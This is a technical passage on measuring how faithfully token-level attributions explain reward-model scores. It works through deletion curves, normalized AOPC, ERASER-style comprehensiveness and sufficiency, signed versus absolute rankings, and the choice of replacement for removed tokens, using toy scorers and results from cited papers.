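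The evaluator must also decide which direction of score change supports the attribution. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) analyze tests for scores where a higher value means stronger support for the output being explained, such as a classifier's probability for its predicted class. They note that for other numerical outputs, one must first specify which changes count in favor of the explanation. With a reward model, this depends on what one wants to know. To find out why a response scored well, one removes the units with the most positive credit and expects the score to fall, while for a response that scored badly, one removes the units with the most negative credit and expects the score to rise.

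Ranking by absolute credit, as Wu and colleagues do in P2T, puts the units with the largest effects first, whether they raise or lower the score. The effects of removing them may therefore cancel out.

### The curves of the two toy scorers

The correct attribution for the error-blind scorer gives the removal order C, B, A, D. For the error-aware scorer it gives C, A, D, B, with the false sentence last. (A and D are tied in both cases, so their order makes no difference.)

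| Units removed | Error-blind score | Normalized | Error-aware score | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.50 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.25 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion area | | 0.34 | | −1.0 |
| Insertion area | | 0.66 | | 2.0 |

The areas of the error-blind scorer look like those of a classifier. All its credits are positive, so every partial response scores between the empty response and the full one. With the error-aware scorer, partial responses can score outside that range. Deleting C, A and D leaves only B, the false sentence, which scores lower than the empty response. During insertion, the first three units raise the score to 3.0, three times that of the full response, before B lowers it to 1.0. Areas can therefore fall outside the range from 0 to 1 whenever a response contains both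 credits and penalties.

On an additive scorer, deleting tokens in random order gives an average deletion area of 0.5. The correct attribution improves on this by 0.16 for the error-blind scorer and by 1.5 for the error-aware scorer. By this measure, the second attribution looks almost ten times as good, although both are exact.

Normalization can also fail. If the error-aware scorer penalized B by 3.0 instead of 2.0, the full response would score 0, the same as the empty one, and the normalized curve would be undefined. With a penalty of 3.5, the full response would score −0.5 and the denominator would be negative. The correct order would then have a deletion area of 4.6 and the exact reverse order one of −3.6, so the worst possible ranking would score better than the best. Even without a change of sign, responses that score close to the empty one have small denominators and can dominate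 an average over many responses. Within one reward model, reporting AOPC in raw score units is safer because it doesn't require this division.

Both curves depend only on the ranking. Koo and colleagues' softmax keeps the error-aware scorer's order, so the areas are still −1.0 and 2.0 and don't reveal that the penalty on the false sentence has become a small reward. If a developer subtracts 5 from every score, the softmax reverses the order, and the test detects this because the deletion area rises from −1.0 to 2.0.

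### Removing the lowest-ranked units first

In the standard deletion curve for the error-aware scorer, the false sentence, B, is removed last, when no other text remains, and the score rises from −2.0 to 0. Removing the lowest-ranked unit first shows the penalty in a more natural setting, because B is removed while the rest of the response is still present. The score then rises from 1.0 to 3.0.

Samek and colleagues also defined this reverse curve, mainly to compare ways of replacing image regions. They expected the score to stay stable while the least relevant regions were removed and to fall only near the end. This is reasonable if the classifier score is never negative, as they assumed, and the lowest-ranked regions are mostly irrelevant background. In a signed reward attribution, however, the lowest-ranked tokens can be among the most influential in the response. The orders below all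 apply to the error-aware scorer.

| Order of removal | Scores | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| Highest credit first (C, A, D, B) | 1, −1, −1.5, −2, 0 | −1.0 |
| Largest absolute credit first, C before B | 1, −1, 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.25 |
| Largest absolute credit first, B before C | 1, 3, 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.25 |
| Lowest credit first (B, A, D, C) | 1, 3, 2.5, 2, 0 | 2.0 |

B and C have the same absolute credit, so an absolute ranking can put either first, and this choice alone moves the area from 0.25 to 1.25. The signed rankings are easier to interpret. A steep early fall in the first row confirms that the top-ranked unit supports the score, and an early rise in the last row confirms that the bottom-ranked unit lowers it.

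The reverse curve, which removes the lowest-ranked units first, is the insertion curve read backwards. After the k lowest-ranked units are removed, the top N − k remain, and the insertion curve scores this same input after adding N − k units. If both curves treat missing text the same way, the areas under them are equal for any model. Here both areas are 2.0. In RISE they differ because deletion replaces missing pixels with a constant color, while insertion uses a blur.

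*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for preferring deletion to insertion because deletion begins with inputs close to the original, while insertion begins with an arbitrary baseline far from any real image. But an insertion curve ends with inputs close to the original. On a reward model, its last few steps add the lowest-ranked tokens to a nearly complete response. A developer looking for penalized text could concentrate on those steps, which require only a few scores.

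A reverse curve can reveal an error only if the scorer penalizes it. The error-blind scorer penalizes nothing, not even the false sentence, so its reverse curve runs 4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 2.0, 0 and never rises.

### Comparing areas across models

Raw areas are no use for comparing how faithful two reward models' attributions are, because reward models differ widely in scale, as Nadaf's measurements showed. Dividing each area by the full score minus the empty score removes the scale, but other differences between models remain.

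*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with small models that take four inputs and score 1 when every input is present and 0 when none is. One adds the inputs with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, another with weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Their correct attributions have AOPCs of 0.75 and 0.90 (the paper averages over the N removals and leaves out the zero at the start). The second model's value is better only because that model relies mostly on one input.

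Interactions between inputs can have an even larger effect. In one of their models, each of two pairs of inputs contributes if either member is present, and in another only if both are. Removing one member of a pair changes nothing in the first model but removes the pair's whole contribution in the second. Depending on the order of removal, the AOPC ranges from 0.325 to 0.6 for the first model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the second, so the worst possible attribution of the second model scores higher than the best possible attribution of the first. A reward model could easily contain both kinds of interaction, for instance if either copy of a repeated warning is enough to earn credit, and a calculation earns credit only when every step is there.

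Real networks also differ in the highest AOPC they can reach. On short Yelp reviews, the maximum was around 0.3 for one sentiment classifier and 0.8 for another, so a value of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that had compared AOPC across models without allowing for this difference. The results in *RISE* show how misleading such comparisons can be. Petsiuk and colleagues write that their values are better for the classifier ResNet50 than for VGG16, and attribute this to ResNet50 being more accurate. The insertion areas are better on ResNet50 (0.727 against 0.666 for their own method), but all four attribution methods they tested have lower, and therefore better, deletion areas on VGG16.

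Normalized AOPC places each result between the worst and best possible for the same model and input:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

where the lowest and highest values come from a search over removal orders. For the error-blind scorer the limits are 1.875 and 3.125, and for the error-aware scorer −0.875 and 2.125. The correct attribution reaches the upper limit on both and scores 1. Ranking the error-aware scorer's units by absolute credit gives 0.58 or 0.25, depending on how one breaks the tie. The denominator can't be negative and is zero only if every order gives the same result, so the method also works for responses that score below the empty one. For reward models this is a considerable advantage over dividing by the full-minus-empty difference.

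Edin and colleagues compared the rankings produced by AOPC and its normalized version for twelve language models, eight attribution methods and five datasets. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For rankings of attribution methods within one model, the correlation was between 0.81 and 0.99. For rankings of models, it was as low as 0.25. The high correlation within one model is expected, because for a single input, normalization subtracts a constant and divides by a positive number, which can't change the order of the methods. The order can change only when scores are averaged over many inputs, because normalization gives the inputs different weights. A developer choosing between attribution methods for one reward model therefore gains little from normalization.

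Trying every order to find the limits is feasible only for very short inputs, so Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which builds up orders step by step and keeps only the B most promising ones. It takes about B·N² runs of the model. With B = 5, an input of 512 tokens took about ten minutes on BERT, a model with 110 million parameters. Running time grows in proportion to model size, so a reward model with 8 billion parameters would need about 12 hours for a response of that length on the same hardware. One of the five datasets required B = 1,000. Working with sentences instead of tokens would take much less computation. AOPC depends on which units are missing at each step, not on the order in which they were removed, so for a response of ten sentences, 1,024 scores are enough to find the exact limits, one for each subset of sentences.

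Normalization leaves other problems. The upper limit is the best result possible under a particular way of removing text, so if the removal distorts the input, it also distorts the limit. Edin and colleagues replaced tokens with a mask token, except in GPT-2, which has none, where they used the end-of-sequence token. Wu and colleagues had their worst results with a similar token. Normalized values also differ between models for unexplained reasons. The best attribution method's value was 0.75 for one classifier and 0.44 for another trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second classifier fits the assumptions of attribution methods less well, but they have not tested this. A value of 1 means only that the ranking is the best possible for that model. The error-blind scorer's attribution has a value of 1 while ranking the false sentence second.

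### Current practice with language models

Recent work on language models usually applies deletion to the log-probability of some text, which, like a reward score, has no lower limit. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) replaces the top 5%, 10% and 20% of context tokens with zero vectors and measures the drop in the log-probability of the correct next token. In one test, a small Llama model predicted the last word of a passage. Removing random tokens gave an AOPC of −0.26, where more negative is better. The best of the paper's new methods reached −1.32, but most of that improvement over chance was also achieved by integrated gradients, a standard method that averages gradients between a neutral baseline and the actual input, which reached −1.19.

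Their methods measure the size of each token's influence but not its sign. This works well here, probably because the most influential words in a passage mostly support the correct ending. In a response of mixed quality, the most influential tokens could just as well lower the reward, and an unsigned ranking would then show the same cancellation seen with the error-aware scorer.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, remove whole reasoning steps and report the area under the curve of log-probability drops, where a larger area is better. On grade-school mathematics problems, their method scored 231 on one reasoning model and 139 on another, while the strongest competing method scored 196 and 123. The competing method's 196 on the first model is higher than their method's 139 on the second. Because the areas are unnormalized, Wei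 and colleagues are right to base their conclusions about methods on comparisons within each model.

Both groups stop after removing 20% of the tokens or steps, which saves computation and keeps the inputs closer to normal text. But when a reward model's tokens are ranked by signed credit, a curve that stops at 20% usually doesn't reach the tokens with negative credit. The same design would therefore test whether the attribution finds the tokens that raise the reward, but not whether it finds the tokens that lower it. A second run that removes the bottom 20% would test this, and would take as much computation as the first.

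### Tests on preference signals

Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, masked a reward model's inputs in order of position rather than attribution. Zang trained the model on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, and divided each test sequence of prompt and response into ten equal parts. Zang then masked the parts one after another from front to back and recorded how often the model still scored the preferred response higher. Accuracy was stable at first and dropped sharply once more than 80% of the sequence was masked.

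Zang also measured how the model's attention accumulated over the ten stages. It grew fairly steadily in pairs the model judged correctly, but jumped towards the end in misjudged pairs. Zang concludes that reward models concentrate too much on late tokens because each token can draw only on those before it, and calls the resulting weakness "attention hacking".

However, the masking result has a simpler explanation. Both responses in a pair follow the same prompt, which in HH-RLHF is often a whole conversation. Masking from the front removes this shared text before reaching the responses, where the two sequences differ. Accuracy could therefore stay high through much of the masking even if the model relied equally on every token. Masking only the responses, once from the front and once from the back, would distinguish between the two explanations.

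Zang's measure is still useful for deletion curves. Accuracy on preference pairs lies between 0 and 1 and means the same for every reward model, so it needs no empty reference or normalization. It also gives the curve a meaningful threshold, the point at which the model's preference flips. However, score changes too small to flip a preference don't affect accuracy. Converting score gaps into Bradley–Terry probabilities would capture some of these changes and still keep the curve between 0 and 1.

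Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, tested signed attributions in both directions, on a preference signal from a language model instead of a reward model. For an input x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, they define

Δ = log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x).

Unlike a single score, the difference Δ has a clear direction, since a higher value always means a stronger preference for the better answer, y⁺. Integrated gradients then divides Δ among the input tokens. A token with positive credit shifts the preference toward y⁺, and one with negative credit shifts it toward y⁻.

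They tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and removed the most positive and the most negative tokens separately. Removing the most negative tokens, as at the start of the reverse curve, raised Δ substantially. Removing the most positive ones, as at the start of the deletion curve, lowered it. Both changes were in the predicted direction, so the signs of the attributions carried information about the models. An unsigned ranking would have put both groups of tokens at the top and hidden this difference.

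Nguyen and colleagues then use the two groups of tokens to adjust the model's internal states while it answers, which raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on TruthfulQA by 13.22%. They describe the negative tokens, which belong to the input rather than the answer, as contributing to undesirable outputs. A word in a question can push a model towards a popular misconception without being wrong itself, so a correct negative sign identifies an influence on the answer rather than the location of the error.

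## Comprehensiveness and sufficiency on a reward score

A deletion curve tracks the reward score as tokens are removed until none are left. Comprehensiveness is the fall in score at one point on that curve, after removing the top-ranked tokens. Sufficiency is the fall in score when only those tokens remain. The usual definitions come from DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER benchmark for text classifiers. Removing text can raise a reward score, for example when the text is an error. Some common versions of the metrics then give no credit to an explanation that consists of exactly that error.

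### The ERASER definitions

Let R be the set of tokens that an explanation selects, s(x) the score of the full text, s(x∖R) the score without R, and s(R) the score of R alone. Then

comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x∖R)

sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(R).

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. In ERASER, s is the probability of the class the classifier predicts for the full text. C is the top-ranked unit for the error-blind scorer, which gives 4.0 to the full response, 2.0 to the response without C, and 2.0 to C alone. Both metrics are therefore 2.0 when C is the explanation.

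Keeping only R is the same as removing everything else, so the sufficiency of R equals the comprehensiveness of the tokens outside R. On an additive scorer, the two metrics for R add up to the full score minus the empty score, here 4.0, so sufficiency adds information only when tokens interact. For example, one copy of a repeated warning can be sufficient even though removing it changes nothing. A calculation step can also be essential even if it adds nothing to the score on its own. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to the explanations, because a list of selected tokens doesn't specify whether the score depends on those tokens or whether they are enough to produce it.

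A token attribution ranks every token, so the evaluator has to choose how many to select. DeYoung and colleagues first used the average number of tokens that people had marked as evidence in each dataset. Reward models rarely come with such markings, so their other option is more useful, which is to average the metric over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. In a 200-token response, these are the top 2, 10, 20, 40 and 100 tokens. They call this average AOPC, after the measure for deletion curves, and compare it with the average for random rankings.

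| Ranking | Movie reviews: comprehensiveness | Movie reviews: sufficiency | MultiRC: comprehensiveness | MultiRC: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

The random row provides a baseline for the others. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, attention was barely more comprehensive than random scores. On movie reviews, attention agreed better than LIME with the passages people had marked, but LIME was more comprehensive. LIME's negative sufficiency score means the classifier was on average more confident when it saw only LIME's top tokens than when it saw the whole text.

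### Normalized and soft forms

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found that a classifier's bias can distort both metrics. Their classifier for personal attacks predicted "no attack" even for empty input. For a harmless comment, an explanation that selected no words at all therefore had almost perfect sufficiency. They correct for this by dividing by the null difference, the full score minus the score of the empty input. In the notation above, their metrics are

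normalized comprehensiveness = max(0, s(x) − s(x∖R)) / (s(x) − s(∅))

normalized sufficiency = 1 − max(0, s(x) − s(R)) / (s(x) − s(∅)).

Higher is now better for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and each score is clipped to the range from 0 to 1. For C on the error-blind scorer, both scores are 0.5.

As with deletion curves, the division fails for responses that score no better than the empty one. It can also mislead when the null difference is positive. Carton and colleagues assume that no explanation should be much more comprehensive than the whole text, but on the error-aware scorer, removing C alone lowers the score by 2.0, while removing everything lowers it by only 1.0. A and D, "Good question." and "Hope that helps.", together score 1.0, the same as the full response, and without them the contributions of B and C cancel to 0. An explanation consisting of these two pleasantries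 therefore gets a perfect 1 on both normalized metrics, although it leaves out the two sentences with the largest effects on the score.

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, object that the usual metrics treat all selected tokens alike, regardless of their attributions. Their soft versions remove part of every token. Soft sufficiency keeps each number in a token's embedding with probability aᵢ, the token's attribution, and soft comprehensiveness keeps it with probability 1 − aᵢ. The most important tokens therefore lose the least under soft sufficiency and the most under soft comprehensiveness. Neither metric requires a cut-off, and both remove few tokens completely.

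The metrics were judged by how often each one rated a real attribution as more faithful than a random one. Averaged over four datasets and five attribution methods, soft comprehensiveness did so 53% of the time, compared with 39% for the normalized version, and soft sufficiency 46%, compared with 35%. These figures are low, since a coin toss would reach 50%. Clipping may be part of the reason, because ties don't count as successes, and clipping gives both attributions a comprehensiveness of 0 whenever removal raises the probability for both.

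The soft forms use aᵢ as a probability, so attributions must be scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the result depends on the scaling. Suppose that a unit of the error-blind scorer that keeps a fraction of its embedding also keeps that fraction of its contribution. The unnormalized soft comprehensiveness of the correct attribution is then 2.75 if the largest entry is scaled to 1, and 1.375 if the entries are scaled to sum to 1. The first scaling has a serious flaw, because it gives every entry of a flat attribution the value 1. The comprehensiveness test then removes the entire response and the sufficiency test removes nothing, so an attribution with no information gets the best possible result on both. Negative credits are also a problem, because a probability can't be negative.

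### Raw score or preference probability

The simplest way to apply these metrics to a reward model is to use the raw score as s. Wu and colleagues do this in effect, since their measure of a token's influence is comprehensiveness for a single token. The score's arbitrary zero point cancels in the subtraction, but drops in score still can't be compared between reward models with different scales.

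The alternative is to convert each score into the predicted probability of beating a fixed rival response to the same prompt:

p(x) = σ(s(x) − s_rival).

Comprehensiveness is then p(x) − p(x∖R). Developers use similar conversions in training. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) rewards a policy with this probability, averaged over several reference responses. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) argues that raw rewards exaggerate the difference between two good responses. It uses a related function that is roughly linear below the reference score and flattens above it.

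The probability has a fixed range and a clear meaning, but its value depends on the rival. The results for C on the error-blind scorer are as follows.

| Rival's score | Probability for full response | Probability without C | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5.0 | 0.9999 | 0.9991 | 0.001 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 3.0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 4.0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 10.0 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |

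Sufficiency has the same values, because C alone also scores 2.0. The raw drop is 2.0 in every row, but against a very weak or very strong rival, the outcome is almost certain with or without C, so even an important sentence appears irrelevant.

The choice of rival can change which attribution method does better on average, though not which of two explanations does better for one response at one cut-off, because a lower score always means a lower probability. Suppose a response scores 4.0, and removing tokens at two cut-offs leaves scores of 3.0 and −1.0 under one method and 1.5 and 1.0 under another. Against a rival scoring −1.0, the first method has the higher average comprehensiveness, 0.25 compared with 0.09. Against a rival scoring 4.0, the second method has the higher average, 0.44 compared with 0.36.

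*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* suggests setting the reference score at the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses. That is a sensible target for training, but a weak response would score so far below it that removing tokens would barely change the response's probability. In preference data, the rejected response is a natural reference for the preferred one. Nadaf's library already divides the score gap between the two, though among components of the network instead of tokens.

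A simpler solution is to use the full response as its own rival. Its probability is then 0.5, and comprehensiveness becomes σ(s(x) − s(x∖R)) − 0.5, which depends only on the drop. For C this gives 0.38, as in the row for a rival scoring 4.0. The scorer predicts that a labeler would prefer the full response to the version without C 88% of the time, 38 points more than if C made no difference. Large drops are still hard to tell apart, since drops of 5 and 9 give 0.493 and 0.4999. The conversion also doesn't fix a very small scale like ArmoRM's, where typical gaps would correspond to probabilities barely above one half.

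The raw score is therefore usually the better choice for comparing attribution methods on one reward model. A difference in raw scores is also the log-odds of preference, and there is a precedent for attributing log-odds. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo attribute the log-odds of default rather than its probability in their procedure for explaining loan refusals, which Shanklin and colleagues analyze.

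### When the explanation is the error

Neither conversion solves the problem of signs. On the error-aware scorer, the full response scores 1.0, and removing B, the false sentence, raises the score to 3.0.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Clipped at zero | Absolute value | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (correct sentence on altitude) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| A ("Good question.") | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
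| B (false sentence) | −2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Someone who wants to know why the response scores only 1.0 would consider explanation B, which selects only the error, the best answer, but it scores poorly on both metrics. Its comprehensiveness is −2.0, which becomes 0 after clipping. That is the same as for an explanation that selects nothing, and lower than for the greeting. Its sufficiency of 3.0 is the worst in the table.

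DeYoung and colleagues don't clip, but they call a negative comprehensiveness counterintuitive if the selected tokens were the reason for the prediction. That is fair for a classifier, where the explanation is supposed to support the predicted class. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that clipping erases the cases in which removing tokens raises the probability, and report that clipping made little practical difference. One likely reason is that a confident classifier has little room to become more confident. A reward score has no upper limit, so their finding doesn't apply to reward models.

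Some researchers use absolute values instead. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, studied a model that gives a text a positive or negative score for agency, roughly how far it expresses the pursuit of goals. They ranked words by the size of their attribution and measured the absolute change in score. This method counts B's effect, but it gives B and C the same value, although one lowers the score and the other raises it. Selecting both gives 0 because their effects cancel.

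In the same paper, Aghababaei and colleagues set attributions to zero for display if their sign disagrees with the overall score, because a negative word like "lazy" in a positively scored sentence might confuse readers. The error-aware scorer's total is positive, so this rule would hide its penalty for the false sentence and nothing else.

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the absolute change by the original probability. On a reward score, this makes the result depend on the arbitrary zero point again. Removing C from the error-blind scorer's response gives 2.0/4.0 = 0.5, but if a developer subtracts 5 from every score, it gives 2.0/1.0 = 2.0. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) adapts the soft metrics to text generation by measuring the distance between the model's next-token predictions before and after the change. Like the absolute change, this distance has no sign.

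### A two-sided version

Testing the two signs separately avoids these problems. The following version is a new derivation from the ERASER definitions, not an established metric. Let P be the k tokens with the most positive credit and N the k tokens with the most negative credit, leaving out any token whose credit has the wrong sign. Then

positive comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x∖P)

negative comprehensiveness = s(x∖N) − s(x).

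The positive-side and negative-side values should both be large. Neither is clipped, so a value below zero means that the attribution has the direction wrong. For the correct attribution of the error-aware scorer and k = 1, both are 2.0. For the error-blind scorer, the positive-side value is again 2.0, and there is no negative-side value because no unit has negative credit. The false sentence appears only on the positive side, once k reaches 2.

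Sufficiency needs a different change. It is meant to check that the unselected text hardly matters, but large effects in that text can cancel, as they did when the two pleasantries got perfect scores. One can instead remove the unselected tokens with positive credit, restore them, and then remove those with negative credit. Each removal should change the score very little. If the explanation consists of A and D, removing C lowers the score by 2.0 and removing B raises it by 2.0, so the explanation fails both tests. Because this check relies on the attribution's own signs, an attribution that wrongly gave B and C small credits of the same sign would still pass. Positive comprehensiveness would catch this error, because removing A and D lowers the score by only 1.0, while removing C and A, the top two tokens of the correct attribution, lowers it by 2.5.

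No published metric seems to have exactly this form, but several come close. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the two signs separately, but only to check their own attributions, and did not define a sufficiency counterpart. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) argues that faithfulness tests neglect whether an attribution has the right sign. In its experiments, most attribution methods produced wrong signs. Raw attention was the worst, and multiplying it by its gradient greatly reduced the problem. For images, *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) scores positive and negative attributions separately and averages the results. It compares them with a region marked by experts, so it measures agreement with people rather than with the model.

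### Whether part of a response can be sufficient

A single phrase can be enough to classify a film review as positive. It is less clear what would be enough for a high reward if the reward model rewards coherence, completeness or length, which are properties of the whole response. A model that rewards coherence should give a low score to a handful of disconnected words, wherever they came from. Every short explanation would then have poor sufficiency, even one that correctly identifies the most influential tokens.

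*My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020) kept only the words with the highest attributions and measured kappa, which measures agreement between scores. With 20–40% of the words, two scoring models still reached 85% of their original kappa, although what remained was "word-soup". *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) removed the lowest-ranked words instead, and a scorer based on the language model BERT kept 95% of its performance without a quarter of the words. By the usual standard, these attributions have good sufficiency. Both papers treat the results as a fault in the scorers, whose scores should fall when an essay no longer makes sense. Good sufficiency on a reward model could likewise mean that the attribution identified the tokens the model relies on, that the model ignores coherence, or both.

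Completeness depends on several parts of a response together. Suppose a reward model gives 3.0 to a response that covers both the boiling point and the effect of altitude, and 0 to anything less. Removing either part lowers the score by 3.0, so each is fully comprehensive, but neither is at all sufficient alone. Carton and colleagues detect such dependence by dropping random tokens from an explanation and measuring both metrics again. The tokens depend on each other if sufficiency worsens quickly while comprehensiveness changes little, and they are redundant if comprehensiveness falls quickly while sufficiency changes little. The researchers found mostly redundancy in the evidence people had marked for classifying single texts such as film reviews, and more dependence where the task was to check a claim or answer against a document.

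The harmless comment in Carton and colleagues' data was harmless because it contained no attack, so it had no words to select as evidence. A reward model for harmlessness may likewise give a response a high score because it contains nothing harmful, but an explanation can't get credit on either metric for identifying that absence.

Length is the easiest of these properties to handle. If a model adds 0.01 for every token, keeping any 20 tokens out of 200 lowers the score by 1.8 points. Subtracting the result for random selections of the same size, which DeYoung and colleagues already report, removes this effect. This subtraction works less well for coherence, because 20 scattered tokens read worse than 20 consecutive ones, so the random selections would have to be broken up in the same way as the explanation.

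## What replaces a removed token

Deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency all require a reward model to score responses with parts missing, and such responses are rare in its training data. When someone removes "90" from "Water boils at 90 °C at sea level", the score may fall because the number mattered, or because "Water boils at °C at sea level" is broken English. How much each cause contributes to the measured drop depends on what replaces the token.

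Suppose the error-aware scorer also subtracted 1.5 from any response with a gap in it. Removing the false sentence, B, would then raise the score by 0.5 instead of 2.0, and removing "Good question." would lower it by 2.0 instead of 0.5. If the scorer subtracted more than 2.0, removing B would lower the score, making B look like a sentence the scorer rewards. A fixed deduction doesn't change the ranking of single removals, but it makes penalties look smaller and credits look larger. Real deductions probably vary, since a missing word in mid-sentence does more damage than a missing pleasantry at the end.

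### Why unfamiliar inputs distort the tests

An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the data a model was trained on. The developers of remove-and-retrain raised the usual objection to such inputs, which is that one can't tell whether performance fell because information was removed or because the input became strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this objection too weak. They point out that, for a single trained model, the output clearly changed because someone replaced the tokens. Training on such inputs might have led to a different response, but it would also have produced a different model.

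Their own argument is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output depends heavily on the model's starting weights, the random seed and the training settings. In their example, a classifier is trained on single words. Replacing the word with a mask token, a symbol for a hidden word, always produces the same input, so every explanation depends on a score that the training data never directly shaped. A reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model, so its scores for broken text could depend more on that model than on the labelers' choices.

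Hase and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement matters. They trained ten copies each of two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, on two datasets. The task in SNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the task in SST-2 is to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They then removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five different ways and compared the accuracy. Using the mask token, or using the attention mask to hide tokens from the rest of the network, lowered accuracy least. Zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token, and cutting tokens out lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than the attention mask. Averaging predictions over replacement text from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. That drop may not mean the inputs were strange, because ordinary new text can change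 the correct answer.

One remedy is to add a second copy of every training example, with the same label but random tokens missing. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Accuracy on inputs with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacements almost disappeared. The faithfulness metrics also changed, and the table gives sufficiency on SNLI in percentage points, where lower is better. Anchors is a method that searches for a few words that almost always preserve the prediction.

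| Explanation method | Ordinary training | Training with missing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |

Anchors beats LIME by 8 points on the ordinary classifiers but loses to it by 4 on those trained with missing tokens. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the best explanation from a random search had a comprehensiveness score of 55.8 on the ordinary classifiers and 31.6 on the others. Hase and colleagues argue that high scores are easier to get on unfamiliar inputs because a search can more easily find a removal that pushes the classifier's confidence to 0 or 1. Some of the difference could also arise because the two sets of classifiers may rely on different words.

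### What each replacement changes besides content

Because the score comes from the last token, a replacement can affect where it is read as well as what the response contains.

| Replacement | Length and positions | Grammar | If it replaces the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (token cut out) | Response gets shorter, later tokens move forward | Often broken | Score comes from an earlier token |
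| Blank | Same, if each blank stays a separate token | Usually broken | Score comes from a blank |
| Padding token | Same | Usually broken | Depends on how the software finds the end |
| Zero vector or average embedding | Same | Usually broken | Score comes from a vector that represents no word |
| Text from a language model | May change | Usually intact | Score comes from a new word |

Deleting a whole sentence often leaves an ordinary response, but deleting single words is riskier. Removing "not" from "This is not safe", for example, leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, so the change in score reflects a claim the original response never made. Deletion also shortens the response, which removes whatever reward the model gives for length.

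Cao and colleagues use blanks, which they describe as a practical approximation, and write that scoring partial sequences "requires careful consideration." Ideally, they suggest, one would keep the chosen units, let the policy write the rest, and average the resulting scores. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025), which restates the method, stresses that the reward model's score describes a completed sequence. Blanks are familiar characters, but some tokenizers merge a row of them into one token, which still shortens the response. Blanks can also carry meaning in code and tables.

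Software uses padding tokens to bring texts to equal length and normally makes the model ignore them, so the model has little chance to learn what one means in the middle of a sentence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that models that write text one token at a time never learned to treat padding tokens or zero vectors as an absence of information. Padding can also cause a software error if a program finds the end of a response by searching for the first padding token, because it will then read the score from the middle of the response. An end-of-turn token, the worst null token in Wu and colleagues' comparison, has a different drawback because it marks the response as complete.

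Zero vectors and average embeddings preserve the length of the response, but neither is the embedding of any word. The average of all embeddings at least lies among those of real words. Hase and colleagues did not test this average, nor blanks or padding. For ordinary models, they recommend either the mask token or the attention mask. Most language models on which developers build reward models have no mask token. The attention mask can hide a token from all later ones, but it can't fully hide the last token, because the reward model computes the score from that token's own state. Evaluators can keep the response's closing marker in every altered version so that the score always comes from the same symbol.

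Replacing a removed token with text from a language model keeps the grammar intact but adds content. A good language model would probably fill the gap in "Water boils at … °C at sea level" with 100, which corrects the sentence. Suppose both toy scorers give a score of 1.0 to a correct sentence about the boiling point.

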